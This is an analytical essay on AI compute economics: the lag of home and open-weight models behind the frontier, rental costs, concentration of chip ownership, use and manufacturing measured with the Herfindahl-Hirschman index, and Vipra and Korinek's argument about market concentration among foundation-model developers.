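### When followers catch up, and when catching up isn't enough

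Followers catch up when performance beyond a certain level adds no benefit. For instance, software that only has to recognise a fixed set of spoken commands gains nothing from understanding rare words. If nothing above 10 were useful in the numerical example, all three actors would be equally well off by year 6, however much the large investor spent. Steeply diminishing returns have a similar effect.

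In winner-takes-all markets, the leader can stay dominant even after losing its technical lead. Google, for instance, built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, so switching to an equally good competitor would be a nuisance for customers. The leader may also have used its early profits to grow large enough to undercut newcomers.

In some fields, people gain only by beating someone else. A trading firm whose program is twice as good as last year's still loses if a competitor's is slightly faster, and the same is true of opposing sides in a lawsuit. These users care how their access to computing power compares with their rivals'. Someone who wants a letter translated can ignore that comparison, because a bank's better model doesn't make the translation worse.

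Released models also weaken the connection between budget and performance. In the example, people can only use models they have trained themselves. When Meta released the parameters of Llama 2 in July 2023, people with a suitable computer could use a model they could not have afforded to train. With a released model, the individual's $10,000 only has to buy hardware to run it. The lag then depends on whether large developers release good models and whether those models fit in a home machine's memory.

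### Frontier models on a home graphics card

In 2025 Epoch AI measured how far the best models for a single gaming card trailed the best models of any kind. Its researchers first worked out the largest model that a card could hold:

memory needed = parameters × bytes per parameter + cache + overhead

They assumed that each parameter was compressed to about 0.54 bytes, that the cache took 6.6 gibibytes for 8,000 tokens, and that other software took another 2 gibibytes. Under these assumptions, an RTX 4090 can run a model with about 27 billion parameters and an RTX 5090 can run one with about 40 billion. They collected test scores up to August 2025 for the best open-weight models within roughly those limits and for the best models overall. They fitted a straight line to each group's scores over time and took the average distance between the lines as the lag.

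| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science questions) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' votes between two models' answers) | 12.4 months |

o1, then OpenAI's best model, scored 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond in December 2024. In July 2025 EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74 per cent. An RTX 5090, which could run it, cost under $2,500 at the time.

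The true lag was probably longer. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers of small models may train them for particular tests, and the lag was longest on LM Arena, which has no fixed set of questions to train for. By the summer of 2025 the best models scored 85 to 87 per cent on GPQA Diamond, which left them little room to improve and makes followers look closer than they would on a harder test. The assumption of 8,000 tokens also favours home cards, because some reasoning models write 20,000 tokens on average. At that length the cache takes about 15 gibibytes, leaving room on an RTX 5090 for only about 25 billion parameters instead of 40 billion.

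### The lag since memory became expensive

Epoch AI's data on gaming cards end just before memory prices rose sharply. For 2026, there are good estimates only for open-weight models of any size. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, these models lagged the best closed models by an average of three months in Epoch AI's earlier estimate and by four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, instead measures the time between the first closed model reaching a given score and the first open model reaching it. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so the lag is 4.3 months for any score that o1-preview was the first closed model to reach and R1 the first open model to reach.

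By this method, open models trail by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on private ones. Both gaps were smallest around the time of R1 and have grown since. The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because developers can't train on their questions. But private benchmarks may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because testers often run open models through outside companies whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse.

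The best open models are also too large to run on a home computer. GLM 5.2, with 744 billion parameters, would take about 400 gigabytes even when compressed, over twelve times the memory of an RTX 5090. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Osman says that it runs on a high-end workstation or a server with eight professional graphics cards, and forecasts that a model running on a single RTX 5090 will match it in about 18 months. The investor Tunguz (2026) estimates in *Pocket Power* that laptops lag the frontier by only three to four months and phones by 23. He bases the phone estimate on a version of Google's Gemma 4 that runs on a phone and matches GPT-4o from May 2024. Matching an old model on a benchmark is easier than matching it in real work, so the lag on laptops is probably much longer than he estimates. If small models trail the best open ones by as much as they did in 2025,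 home users are a little further behind the frontier than they were then.

Higher memory prices can't explain much of this. Open models began to lose ground early in 2025, before the shortage, and the memory limit of Apple's laptops had not changed since 2023. Home users' progress has come mostly from software that makes better use of the same memory. Many newer models, called mixtures of experts, use only a small part of their parameters for each token. gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion at a time, so an M4 Max can generate 40 to 60 tokens per second with it, several times as many as with Llama 3 70B. Stronger compression also helps. A compressed version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, fits into 81 gigabytes.

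The laptop figures probably exaggerate how suddenly home models improved. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* lists Llama 3.3 70B, with a score of 14, as the best choice in March 2025. However, Qwen 2.5 72B had already scored 16, and Epoch AI's data include much stronger small reasoning models from that month. The scores also come from uncompressed models. The compressed versions used on a laptop typically score one to three points lower, and DeepSeek V4 Flash loses somewhat more.

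The shortage has made it more expensive to get started. By July 2026, an RTX 5090 cost more than double its launch price. Better software offsets some of the increase. In late 2024, the best model for a large laptop needed about 40 gigabytes of memory, which would have cost $65 at the June 2025 price of the Corsair memory kit. Qwen3.6 27B, released in April 2026, scores almost three times as high and needs 15 gigabytes, which cost $117 at the September 2026 price. The memory for a much better model therefore costs nearly twice as much, although the price per gigabyte rose almost fivefold. This comparison only gives an idea of the scale, because these modules don't fit in a MacBook or a graphics card.

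People who already own a good machine have lost nothing, but those who need to buy one pay more or settle for less memory. A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory can comfortably run a 15-gigabyte model alongside other programs, but one with 16 can't. When manufacturers save money by fitting less memory, buyers can't run some of the best home models.

### Renting instead of owning

A home card sits idle most of the day, while a cloud company can keep its chips busy with work from many customers. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA B200* (2026) lists rental prices for a B200 of $3.50 an hour at Vultr, $5.89 at RunPod and $14.00 at Oracle, so a small customer who doesn't shop around can pay four times as much as one who does. At the lowest price, the $4,329 that an RTX 5090 cost in July 2026 would pay for about 1,240 hours on a B200, or two hours a day for 20 months. Someone who uses AI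 that little is better off renting the much more powerful chip, even without counting the electricity a home card uses. Someone who runs a model around the clock would spend the same amount on rental in 52 days.

Most people who rent computing power pay an AI developer for results rather than renting a chip. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of results of a given quality has been falling several-fold a year. Renting also gives households access to models too large for any home machine on the day they come out. Thompson and Spanuth saw renting as a remedy for the slow lane, because a cloud company can pay for a specialised chip that thousands of small users would never manage to order together.

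Renters still compete with larger customers for capacity. In an analysis of whether AI companies will run short of compute, Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of frontier models for those willing to pay, while everyday users move to smaller, cheaper ones. These users would not necessarily lose any capability, because small models are improving fast enough to soon match today's frontier. The models they use would keep getting better, but only customers with large budgets could afford the best ones.

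Renting also gives the user less control than owning. Pilz and colleagues point out that the developer can charge for each use, can block some uses and usually prevents customers from changing the model. Small firms that send confidential documents to an outside company put their data at risk, and *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* describes even a dedicated rented chip as only a partial solution. A firm that downloads an open-weight model can keep using it on its own card for as long as the card works, whatever happens to prices or to the developer. A firm that values this control may prefer a model that is a year behind to a better one it can only rent.

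## Concentration: who owns, uses and makes computing power

The argument's second conclusion is that ownership of compute concentrates among large buyers. Ownership is concentrated when a few companies own most of the chips, use when a few run most of the calculations, and production when a few design or manufacture most of the hardware. The same chip can count towards a different company under each measure. At the end of 2025, Project Rainier, an Amazon data-centre campus in Indiana, held Trainium2 chips equivalent to around 500,000 H100s. Amazon designed and owns them, TSMC made them and Anthropic uses them.

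### Two measures of concentration

The simplest measure of concentration adds up the shares of the largest few holders, often the top five, but it doesn't show how those shares are divided among them. Suppose five firms have 15 per cent each in one market, while in a second market one firm has 55 per cent and four have 5 per cent each. The top five hold 75 per cent in both, but only the second market has a dominant firm.

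The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) picks up the difference because it squares each firm's percentage share before adding:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …

Leaving aside the small firms that make up the remaining quarter, the first market scores 5 × 15² = 1,125 and the second scores 55² + 4 × 5² = 3,125. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce that score, about nine for the first market and three for the second.

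Competition authorities use the index to decide which mergers to examine. The 2023 merger guidelines of the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The previous guidelines, from 2010, set the threshold at 2,500. A merger of firms with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*. Under the 2023 guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the market above 1,800.

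### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The companies don't publish their holdings, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer sold, mostly from revenue and average prices, and then divides them among buyers.

To divide Nvidia's compute among its owners, Epoch AI starts from the company's statements to investors that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. It splits that portion using financial analysts' estimates, which for 2025 gives Microsoft about 21 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Meta 13, Amazon and Google 9 each, and Oracle 7 or 8. It then checks the results against each company's capital spending. For example, it raised Meta's share from 11 to 13 per cent because the lower figure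 implied that Nvidia chips were taking a shrinking part of Meta's budget during an AI boom. It credits all of Google's TPUs to Google and all of Amazon's own chips to Amazon. By this estimate, the five companies own about 60 per cent of Nvidia's compute, and Google's and Amazon's own chips account for most of the difference between that and 71 per cent.

Epoch AI first published lower figures in its newsletter, putting the five companies' share at about two thirds, up from about 60 per cent at the start of 2024. In April Epoch AI (2026) found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other", which inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents. Correcting the error raised the five companies' share from 68 to 71 per cent, because their holdings stayed at about 14.25 million while the world total fell from 21 million to 20 million.

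The five companies' 71 per cent share mostly reflects recent purchases. The quarterly estimates in Emberson's data add up to roughly 2.5 million H100-equivalents sold by March 2024, against 20 million by the end of 2025. If the companies' share of the stock rose from 63 to 71 per cent over that period, they must have bought about 72 per cent of the computing power sold in between. Because the stock has been growing fast, a change in who buys new chips would noticeably change ownership shares within a year or two.

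*Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (Network World, 2026) gives Epoch AI's estimates for each company. The shares below are those estimates divided by a world total of 20 million.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11.25% | 127 |
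| Oracle | 1 million | 5% | 25 |
| **All five** | **14.25 million** | **71%** | **1,239** |

The remaining 29 per cent belongs to many owners. The largest is probably the neocloud CoreWeave, which had about 852,000 H100-equivalents, or 4.3 per cent. If CoreWeave is the largest, this group adds at most 29 × 4.3, or about 125 points, to the HHI for ownership. The total is therefore between about 1,240 and 1,365, roughly what it would be if seven or eight companies of equal size owned everything.

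The index is well below the guidelines' line of 1,800. Combining Microsoft's chips with Google's would raise it by 875 points, taking it above that line, while combining Amazon's with Meta's would add about 280 and leave it below. These comparisons are rough because the guidelines apply to the sale of a product, and many of these chips never serve an outside customer. Meta has no cloud business, and Google says only about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division.

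The estimates could also be wrong by several percentage points. In March Epoch AI (2026) cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after switching to Amazon's own disclosures. With the old figure, Amazon's share would be nearly 16 per cent instead of 12.5. Epoch AI also defines ownership informally, as control. It attributes all of a jointly owned data centre to the technology company that runs it, and rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out. Hyperscalers also rent chips. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and passes it on to its own customers, and Meta has deals with Google and CoreWeave, so these companies control more compute than they own.

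The ranking of owners also depends on how computing power is measured. In mid-2026 Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up half of the world's peak compute but 73 per cent of its capacity for running AI agents, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. Google has about four fifths of its compute in TPUs, while Microsoft relies almost entirely on Nvidia, so Google's lead over Microsoft would probably shrink or disappear by the second measure.

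In other counts, too, a few owners hold most of the capacity. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* cites an Oxford University report in which nine companies control about 70 per cent of the market for AI computing hubs. American companies run 87 of those hubs, Chinese 39 and European six. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm cited by Network World, estimates that hyperscale operators have 48 per cent of the world's total data centre capacity and will have 67 per cent by 2031. The share on firms' own premises has fallen from 56 per cent in 2018 to 32 per cent now.

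According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Chinese companies officially own just over 5 per cent. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in another 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which would raise that share to between 8 and 9 per cent. Counting the smuggled chips reduces the "Other" category and leaves the hyperscalers' share unchanged.

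### Who uses the chips

Use is harder to estimate than ownership because developers rarely disclose which chips they run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) infers use from the electrical power of the data centres developers occupy, their spending on compute and known details of particular sites. The estimates cover all the compute that five frontier developers used for research, training and running models in December 2025.

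| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because nobody outside those companies knows how they divide their chips between AI research, advertising and, at Google, cloud customers. Google DeepMind's compute could have been anywhere from just over half of OpenAI's to more than OpenAI's.

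The medians add up to about 6.1 million, which is 38 per cent of the world's working AI compute if new chips take three months to install and 51 per cent if they take six. In May 2026, before publishing these estimates, Epoch AI had reached a similar result with a rougher method. It estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the total. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's compute and probably gave around half of it to their frontier laboratories, which added about 15 per cent. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, which might add another 5 per cent. Epoch AI concluded that the five developers probably used less than half.

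The rest goes to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and AI other than chatbots. Instagram, for example, uses large models running on Meta's chips to choose what to show its users. Nobody has published a breakdown, so only a minimum HHI for use can be calculated. The five developers, with 38 per cent of the total, contribute about 325 points, a quarter of what the five largest owners contribute to the HHI for ownership. Use is probably less concentrated than ownership, although a full count would have to add the chips that Google and Meta use for search and advertising.

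Use could become more concentrated quickly, though. Epoch AI illustrates this with the two largest independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, which it assumes start with 20 per cent of the world's compute between them. Suppose they quadruple their compute each year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world total triples. Their share after *t* years is

20% × (4/3)^*t*

If the two companies' share of chips grows by a factor of 4/3 a year, it will double in about 2.4 years (ln 2 ÷ ln(4/3)) and reach 84 per cent after five. A few months later, the companies would need more chips than exist. The trend must therefore break by then, either because the developers slow down or because factories speed up.

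The result is sensitive to both growth rates. The world's stock of AI compute actually grew 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026. If the two developers still quadrupled theirs each year, their share would double in 1.6 years, but if they only tripled it, doubling would take 4.8 years. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Spending is an imperfect guide to compute because the hourly price of a chip changes. Even so, if the world total keeps growing 2.6 times a year, these rates suggest that both companies are still gaining share.

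Some of these users are also becoming owners. In late 2025 and early 2026 Anthropic ordered $21 billion of Google's seventh-generation TPUs from Broadcom, which helps Google design them. Broadcom's chief executive has spoken of one gigawatt of chips for Anthropic in 2026. At about 1,700 watts per chip, that would be roughly 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025. Such an order lowers the hyperscalers' share of ownership but gives more compute to one of the largest users.

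### Who makes the hardware

Production is much more concentrated than ownership. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make about 90 per cent of the world's DRAM. The HHI is lowest when firms have equal shares, so these three contribute at least 3 × 30² = 2,700. With shares of 40, 30 and 20 per cent, they would contribute 2,900. The same companies make almost all high-bandwidth memory, where the minimum is about 3,333.

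Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips. According to Emberson, it accounts for over 60 per cent of total AI compute, which alone adds more than 60² = 3,600 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Google's TPUs, at about 20 per cent, bring the index to around 4,000. Measured by spending, the index is at least 6,400, because Nvidia's H100, H200, GB200 and GB300 chips made up 80 per cent of what buyers spent on AI chips in late 2025. Nvidia's two shares differ partly because customers pay its profit margin, while Epoch AI values a TPU at what Google pays for it.

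TSMC makes nearly all AI chips except Huawei's, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. If TSMC's share of manufacturing is 95 per cent, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration is above 9,000.

| What the firms hold | Largest holders | Approximate HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI compute | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | at least 325 |
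| Ownership of AI compute | Google, Microsoft, Amazon | 1,240–1,365 |
| Production of DRAM | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron | at least 2,700 |
| Design of AI chips, by compute | Nvidia, Google | about 4,000 |
| Manufacture of AI chips | TSMC | above 9,000, if TSMC has 95% |

On these figures, the owners of computing power are the least concentrated group that a small firm depends on for hardware, although the argument about cheaper compute is usually about them. The hyperscalers buy from suppliers that are more concentrated than they are, which is one reason Google and Amazon design their own chips.

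### Custom chips and the advantage of size

The argument that cheaper computing power leads to concentration depends largely on the claim that only large buyers can get the cheapest computing power. Google's chips are the best example. Emberson's price and chip-count data for late 2024 show what a unit of peak computing power cost.

| Chip | Price per chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Price per H100-equivalent |
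|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1 | $25,000 |
| Google TPU v5p | $6,022 | 0.46 | $13,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,059 | 0.93 | $4,400 |

A TPU v6e therefore gave Google nearly six times the peak performance per dollar of an H100. Nvidia's GB300 has since cut that advantage by more than half. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* estimates the TPU price as production cost plus Broadcom's profit, so the table still compares Google's cost, excluding design, with Nvidia's selling price.

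The design cost also keeps small firms from designing their own chips, as in Thompson and Spanuth's account of the slow lane. If designing a chip and its software cost $1 billion (an invented figure), the design would cost $1,250 for each of the 800,000 TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026. A firm that needed 20,000 chips would pay $50,000 per chip for the design, twice the price of a finished H100.

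Large customers can benefit from custom chips without using any. SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI got about 30 per cent off the cost of its Nvidia-based computing because it could credibly threaten to switch to TPUs. A university could not get a discount by making the same threat.

Hyperscalers also pay less for ordinary Nvidia hardware, but not by much. SemiAnalysis puts their discount on servers at 5 to 10 per cent compared with two groups of neoclouds. Epoch AI converts this into chips with a simple formula. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, a dollar buys them

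(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

times as many chips as the average customer gets. With *h* at one half, that is 1.03 to 1.06, far too little to explain how five companies came to own most of the world's AI compute.

Access to money probably matters more. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), a running tally of company forecasts, puts the combined 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $735 billion to $750 billion. The forecast total was a little over $640 billion at the start of the year. CoreWeave, which cites an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 American and European neoclouds combined, plans to spend $30 billion to $35 billion, less than a twentieth as much. Some of the four companies' spending goes on other things, such as Amazon's warehouses, but the gap is still very large.

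The four companies can pay for much of this from their profits in advertising, software and retailing. A neocloud has to borrow, often against the chips themselves, and lenders charge more when the borrower is young and the collateral loses value quickly. Suppose a hyperscaler borrows at 5 per cent and a neocloud at 12 per cent, and each repays a $34,000 loan for a chip over four years. The hyperscaler pays about $9,600 a year and the neocloud about $11,200, or 17 per cent more. Large companies can also secure memory more easily, since suppliers now want large payments in advance.

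### Whether falling cost is the cause

All of these advantages come from being large, and they would exist even if computing power had stopped getting cheaper. With custom chips, size is mostly the cause of cheap computing power, not the result. Google's compute is cheap because Google buys so much of it. The savings then let it buy still more, which can widen the lead it already had from its size.

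Falling cost could also raise the hyperscalers' share directly if they respond to a lower price more strongly than other buyers do. If the price falls by a factor of *k*, the difference between the two groups' elasticities determines how much the ratio of large buyers' purchases to small buyers' purchases changes:

*k*^(ε_large − ε_small)

The five hyperscalers bought about 1.7 times as much compute as everyone else up to March 2024, and about 2.6 times as much from then until the end of 2025, so the ratio grew by a factor of 1.5. If a dollar bought roughly twice as much compute in the later period, the hyperscalers' price elasticity of demand would only have to exceed other buyers' by 0.6 for cheaper compute to explain the whole increase. That is quite plausible, but nobody has measured the two elasticities separately. The ratio could also have risen because the hyperscalers' profits, or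 their confidence in AI, grew faster than other buyers'.

Nvidia's sales offer a partial test, because performance per dollar improved most when customers moved to Blackwell in late 2024 and 2025. If cheaper chips favoured the largest buyers, their share of Nvidia's sales should have risen in those years. Large cloud companies brought in about 45 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2024 and about 50 per cent from January to July 2025. In the quarter to January 2026, the top five customers, a group that now included Meta, brought in slightly over 50 per cent, and Nvidia said that other customers had led its growth. Epoch AI's model estimates that the five companies' share fell from roughly 60 to 53 per cent in that quarter. One quarter may not reflect a lasting change, but it fits poorly with the idea that each improvement in chips concentrates ownership among the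 largest buyers.

Nvidia does not want to depend on a few large buyers, because a chip maker with five dominant customers has to accept their terms. It therefore invests directly in neoclouds and helps them grow. One of these, CoreWeave, went from 53,000 GPUs at the end of 2023 to about 497,000 two years later. Projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", which governments outside the United States promote and companies mostly own, brought in another 15 per cent of its data-centre revenue in 2025. Google has also begun selling its TPUs, which it designed for its own use, to other companies, including competitors, though so far only to very large ones.

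Cheaper rental spreads the use of computing power, but it may concentrate ownership, since a firm that can rent at a good price has less reason to buy. Falling costs would then have concentrated ownership by leading small firms to rent, without larger buyers outcompeting them for hardware.

The hyperscalers' share also has causes that have little to do with the price of an operation. Google and Meta would have needed large numbers of AI chips to choose advertisements and videos even without chatbots. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already had data centres, electricity contracts and cloud customers when demand for AI took off. American export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips, and China's share of the world's compute fell. Firms were already moving from their own server rooms to hyperscale data centres before ChatGPT.

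The shift from public to private ownership of the largest machines also began earlier. In Epoch AI's dataset of leading AI supercomputers, which Human Progress summarises, industry's share of computing power rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. Each year, the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5 times and their hardware cost doubled, so a dollar bought about 25 per cent more computing power. Governments and universities fell behind even as computing became cheaper, because companies used the improvement to build bigger machines and also doubled their spending on them each year.

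A fall in demand could concentrate ownership further. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, compares AI with the American railways and warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a crash. Borrowing costs make this plausible. In the example of the $34,000 chip, the neocloud must earn $1.28 for every hour of the four years to repay its loan, and the hyperscaler $1.09, before either pays for electricity or a building. If rents fell far enough, the neocloud would default first. The hyperscaler could cover its losses from other businesses and buy the neocloud's chips from the lenders, probably for much less than they cost new.

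## Whether concentrated ownership is an economic problem

Five companies own about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, but whether that harms the economy depends on which harm people mean. Some object that demand from data centres makes the memory and computers they buy more expensive. Others fear that a few owners can keep prices high or shut out competitors. Still others worry that universities and other users whose work benefits the public can't afford enough computing power. Each complaint needs its own evidence, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

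### Paying more because others want the same thing

In the earlier example of two buyers sharing 100 units of memory, the AI boom raised the price from 10 to 40. Consumers bought 40 units instead of 70, and data centres took the other 30. Consumers lost, because they paid 1,200 more for the 40 units they still bought and went without 30 units they would have bought at the old price.

Those 30 units were worth between 10 and 40 each to consumers, or 750 in total, and between 40 and 70 each to data centres, or 1,650 in total. Moving them to data centres therefore raised the total value that buyers got from the memory by 900. The extra 1,200 went to the memory makers, a payment economists call a transfer. It may be unfair, but it is not a market failure, which occurs when free trade leaves resources in a worse use than some other arrangement would.

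Memory prices would have risen just as far if a thousand small companies had run the data centres and wanted the same amount of memory, so concentrated ownership did not cause the increase. A government that wants to help households can give them money to spend on memory or on something they need more.

This reasoning depends on buyers' willingness to pay being a good guide to value, which it may not be here. A rich company can outbid a poor household for something the household needs more. Data-centre owners are also betting on future profits, and if AI earns less than they expect, some of the 1,650 will not materialise. The example also assumes that the memory makers produce as much as they can. If they held back supply to keep prices up, the complaint would be about market power.

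### Concentration and market power

Market power is the ability to keep a price above cost without losing so many customers that it stops being profitable. A model named after the French economist Augustin Cournot connects it to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). Firms sell an identical product and each decides how much to supply. Their average profit margin, weighted by market share, is then

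(price − cost) ÷ price = HHI ÷ (10,000 × ε)

where ε is the price elasticity of demand for the whole market. If ε is 1, an index of 1,300, roughly that for ownership of AI compute, implies an average margin of 13 per cent. Britain's cloud market is more concentrated. Amazon and Microsoft each have about 40 per cent of it and Google has 10, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft* (2026). Those shares give an index of at least 3,300 and a margin of 33 per cent.

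The formula is only a starting point, because the result depends on how firms compete. In Bertrand competition, where firms compete on price and each can serve every customer, two firms are enough to push the price down to cost. That result fails when capacity is full, because a firm with no spare chips gains nothing by undercutting its rivals. Owners of compute should therefore have more power over prices in a shortage, as in early 2026, than when machines stand idle.

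The index can also rise while prices fall. Suppose two firms in the Cournot model face demand of 100 − *p*, and each has a cost of 20 per unit. They split the market equally and the price is about 47. If one firm designs a better chip and cuts its cost to 5, its share rises to 63 per cent and the index goes from 5,000 to about 5,330, but the price falls to about 42. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's supply chains, cites the economist Carl Shapiro, who argues that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power, because efficient firms may simply be winning customers. Google's cheap TPUs could raise its share in this way.

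Market power is easier to see among chip designers than among chip owners. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for production, has been around 70 to 75 per cent in recent years. This overstates its profit because some of the money goes to research, but few hardware companies have similar margins. Large owners may limit Nvidia's power by switching to other chips or threatening to, but small buyers benefit only if Nvidia cuts its prices for everyone.

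### Vipra and Korinek's argument

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) makes the best-known economic case for worrying about concentration in AI. A foundation model is a large AI model that developers can adapt to many uses. The paper is about the companies that sell these models, and it discusses computing power as one of the things a new competitor would need.

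The argument begins with costs. Training a model is expensive and happens before the developer sells anything, while answering one more question costs little. The average cost of a token is therefore

training cost ÷ tokens sold + running cost per token

Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. A developer that sold 10 trillion tokens would need $10 per million tokens to recover $100 million, but one that sold 100 trillion would need only $1. A newcomer with a tenth of the sales would have to charge $9 more per million tokens for an equally good model, or lose money until it had grown. The same model can both correct code and plan holidays, so a company that already sells it for one purpose can enter another market cheaply.

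Newcomers face other barriers too. They need scarce and expensive chips, and data, much of which belongs to large technology companies. They also have to hire researchers from the leading developers, usually at a premium. They cannot simply copy the leaders' methods, which are now mostly secret. Vipra and Korinek did not think the computing cost of a model like GPT-4 would deter competitors for long. They expected the real barrier to be the cost of each larger model, leaving a few companies at the frontier and strong competition behind it.

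Another concern is vertical integration, where one company controls several stages of production. A cloud company that invests in an AI developer could refuse to rent chips to the developer's competitors, or charge them more. Microsoft, for example, invested in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. An AI developer could likewise favour its own products over those of firms that build on its model.

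Vipra and Korinek concede in a footnote that a single producer would in principle be the most efficient arrangement, because training several large models to do the same job wastes money. Economists call an industry like this a natural monopoly. But a single producer could also charge far more than its costs, so Vipra and Korinek suggest regulating the leading developers somewhat like electricity companies, with rules on price, quality and equal access.

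Integration can save customers money as well. Suppose an hour on a chip costs $1 to provide, and a cloud company and an AI developer each add 50 per cent. The customer pays $2.25. A merged company that added 50 per cent once would charge $1.50, though it might add more.

### What changed in the revised version

A year later the market looked very different. In September 2023 GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on LM Arena, the leaderboard based on users' votes. It converts the difference in two models' scores, Δ, into the chance that users prefer the higher-ranked one:

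1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

Korinek and Vipra wrote that there would be little reason for concern if competition among the leading AI developers stayed as fierce as it was. OpenAI's best model was 37 points ahead of Google's, which meant it won only 55 per cent of comparisons between the two. OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92 per cent in under 20 months, and many observers thought the leading developers were barely covering their running costs. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three 17 months after he founded it. Korinek and Vipra took this to mean that anyone willing to spend enough could still enter the market.

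They were not confident that it would. Online platforms such as search engines and social networks also started with many loss-making competitors, until most gave up and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Their markets "tipped", as economists say, because of economies of scale, users' reluctance to switch, and services that improved as more people joined. The last of these is weaker for AI, since ChatGPT is hardly more useful to one person because a neighbour uses it. But a developer with the best AI model can use it to build the next one faster, and if progress does not get harder too quickly, its lead grows.

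Rising costs also push the market towards tipping. The number of companies a market can support is roughly its total gross profit divided by each company's fixed costs. Suppose a market supports nine developers and the cost of a leading model triples each year, close to the 3.09-fold growth in spending on training compute that Korinek and Vipra cite. If gross profits only double each year, the market supports six developers after one year and four after two. If profits also triple, it still supports nine. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether costs or profits will grow faster. *Concentrating intelligence*, the version they published in the journal *Economic Policy* in 2025, also describes both fierce competition and a possible tendency towards concentration.

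### Falling prices and rented chips as signs of competition

The price of a result of a given quality has kept falling since then, though Zhu found no clear decline in token prices between January and July 2026. Falling prices are weaker evidence of competition than they seem, because a monopolist usually cuts its price too when its costs fall, though by less. Gundlach and colleagues also estimate that most of the decline comes from better software rather than lower profit margins.

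Several chip owners have supplied their competitors. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent a whole data centre to Anthropic, Google sold TPUs to companies that compete with its own models, and OpenAI was renting from four cloud companies besides Microsoft, which had once been its only provider. These owners preferred the income to the harm they could do competitors by refusing, whereas owners in Vipra and Korinek's scenario use their control of computing power to keep competitors out.

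That choice makes sense when a competitor can rent elsewhere. If Google refused to rent to Anthropic, Anthropic could go to Amazon, and Google would only lose the income. Refusing is useful only when the other cloud companies are full or all refuse too. In March 2026, when cloud companies had sold out of GPUs, an owner could have seriously harmed a competitor by turning it away. The November rent cuts suggest that refusal was less likely then, because an owner with idle machines has every reason to accept any paying customer.

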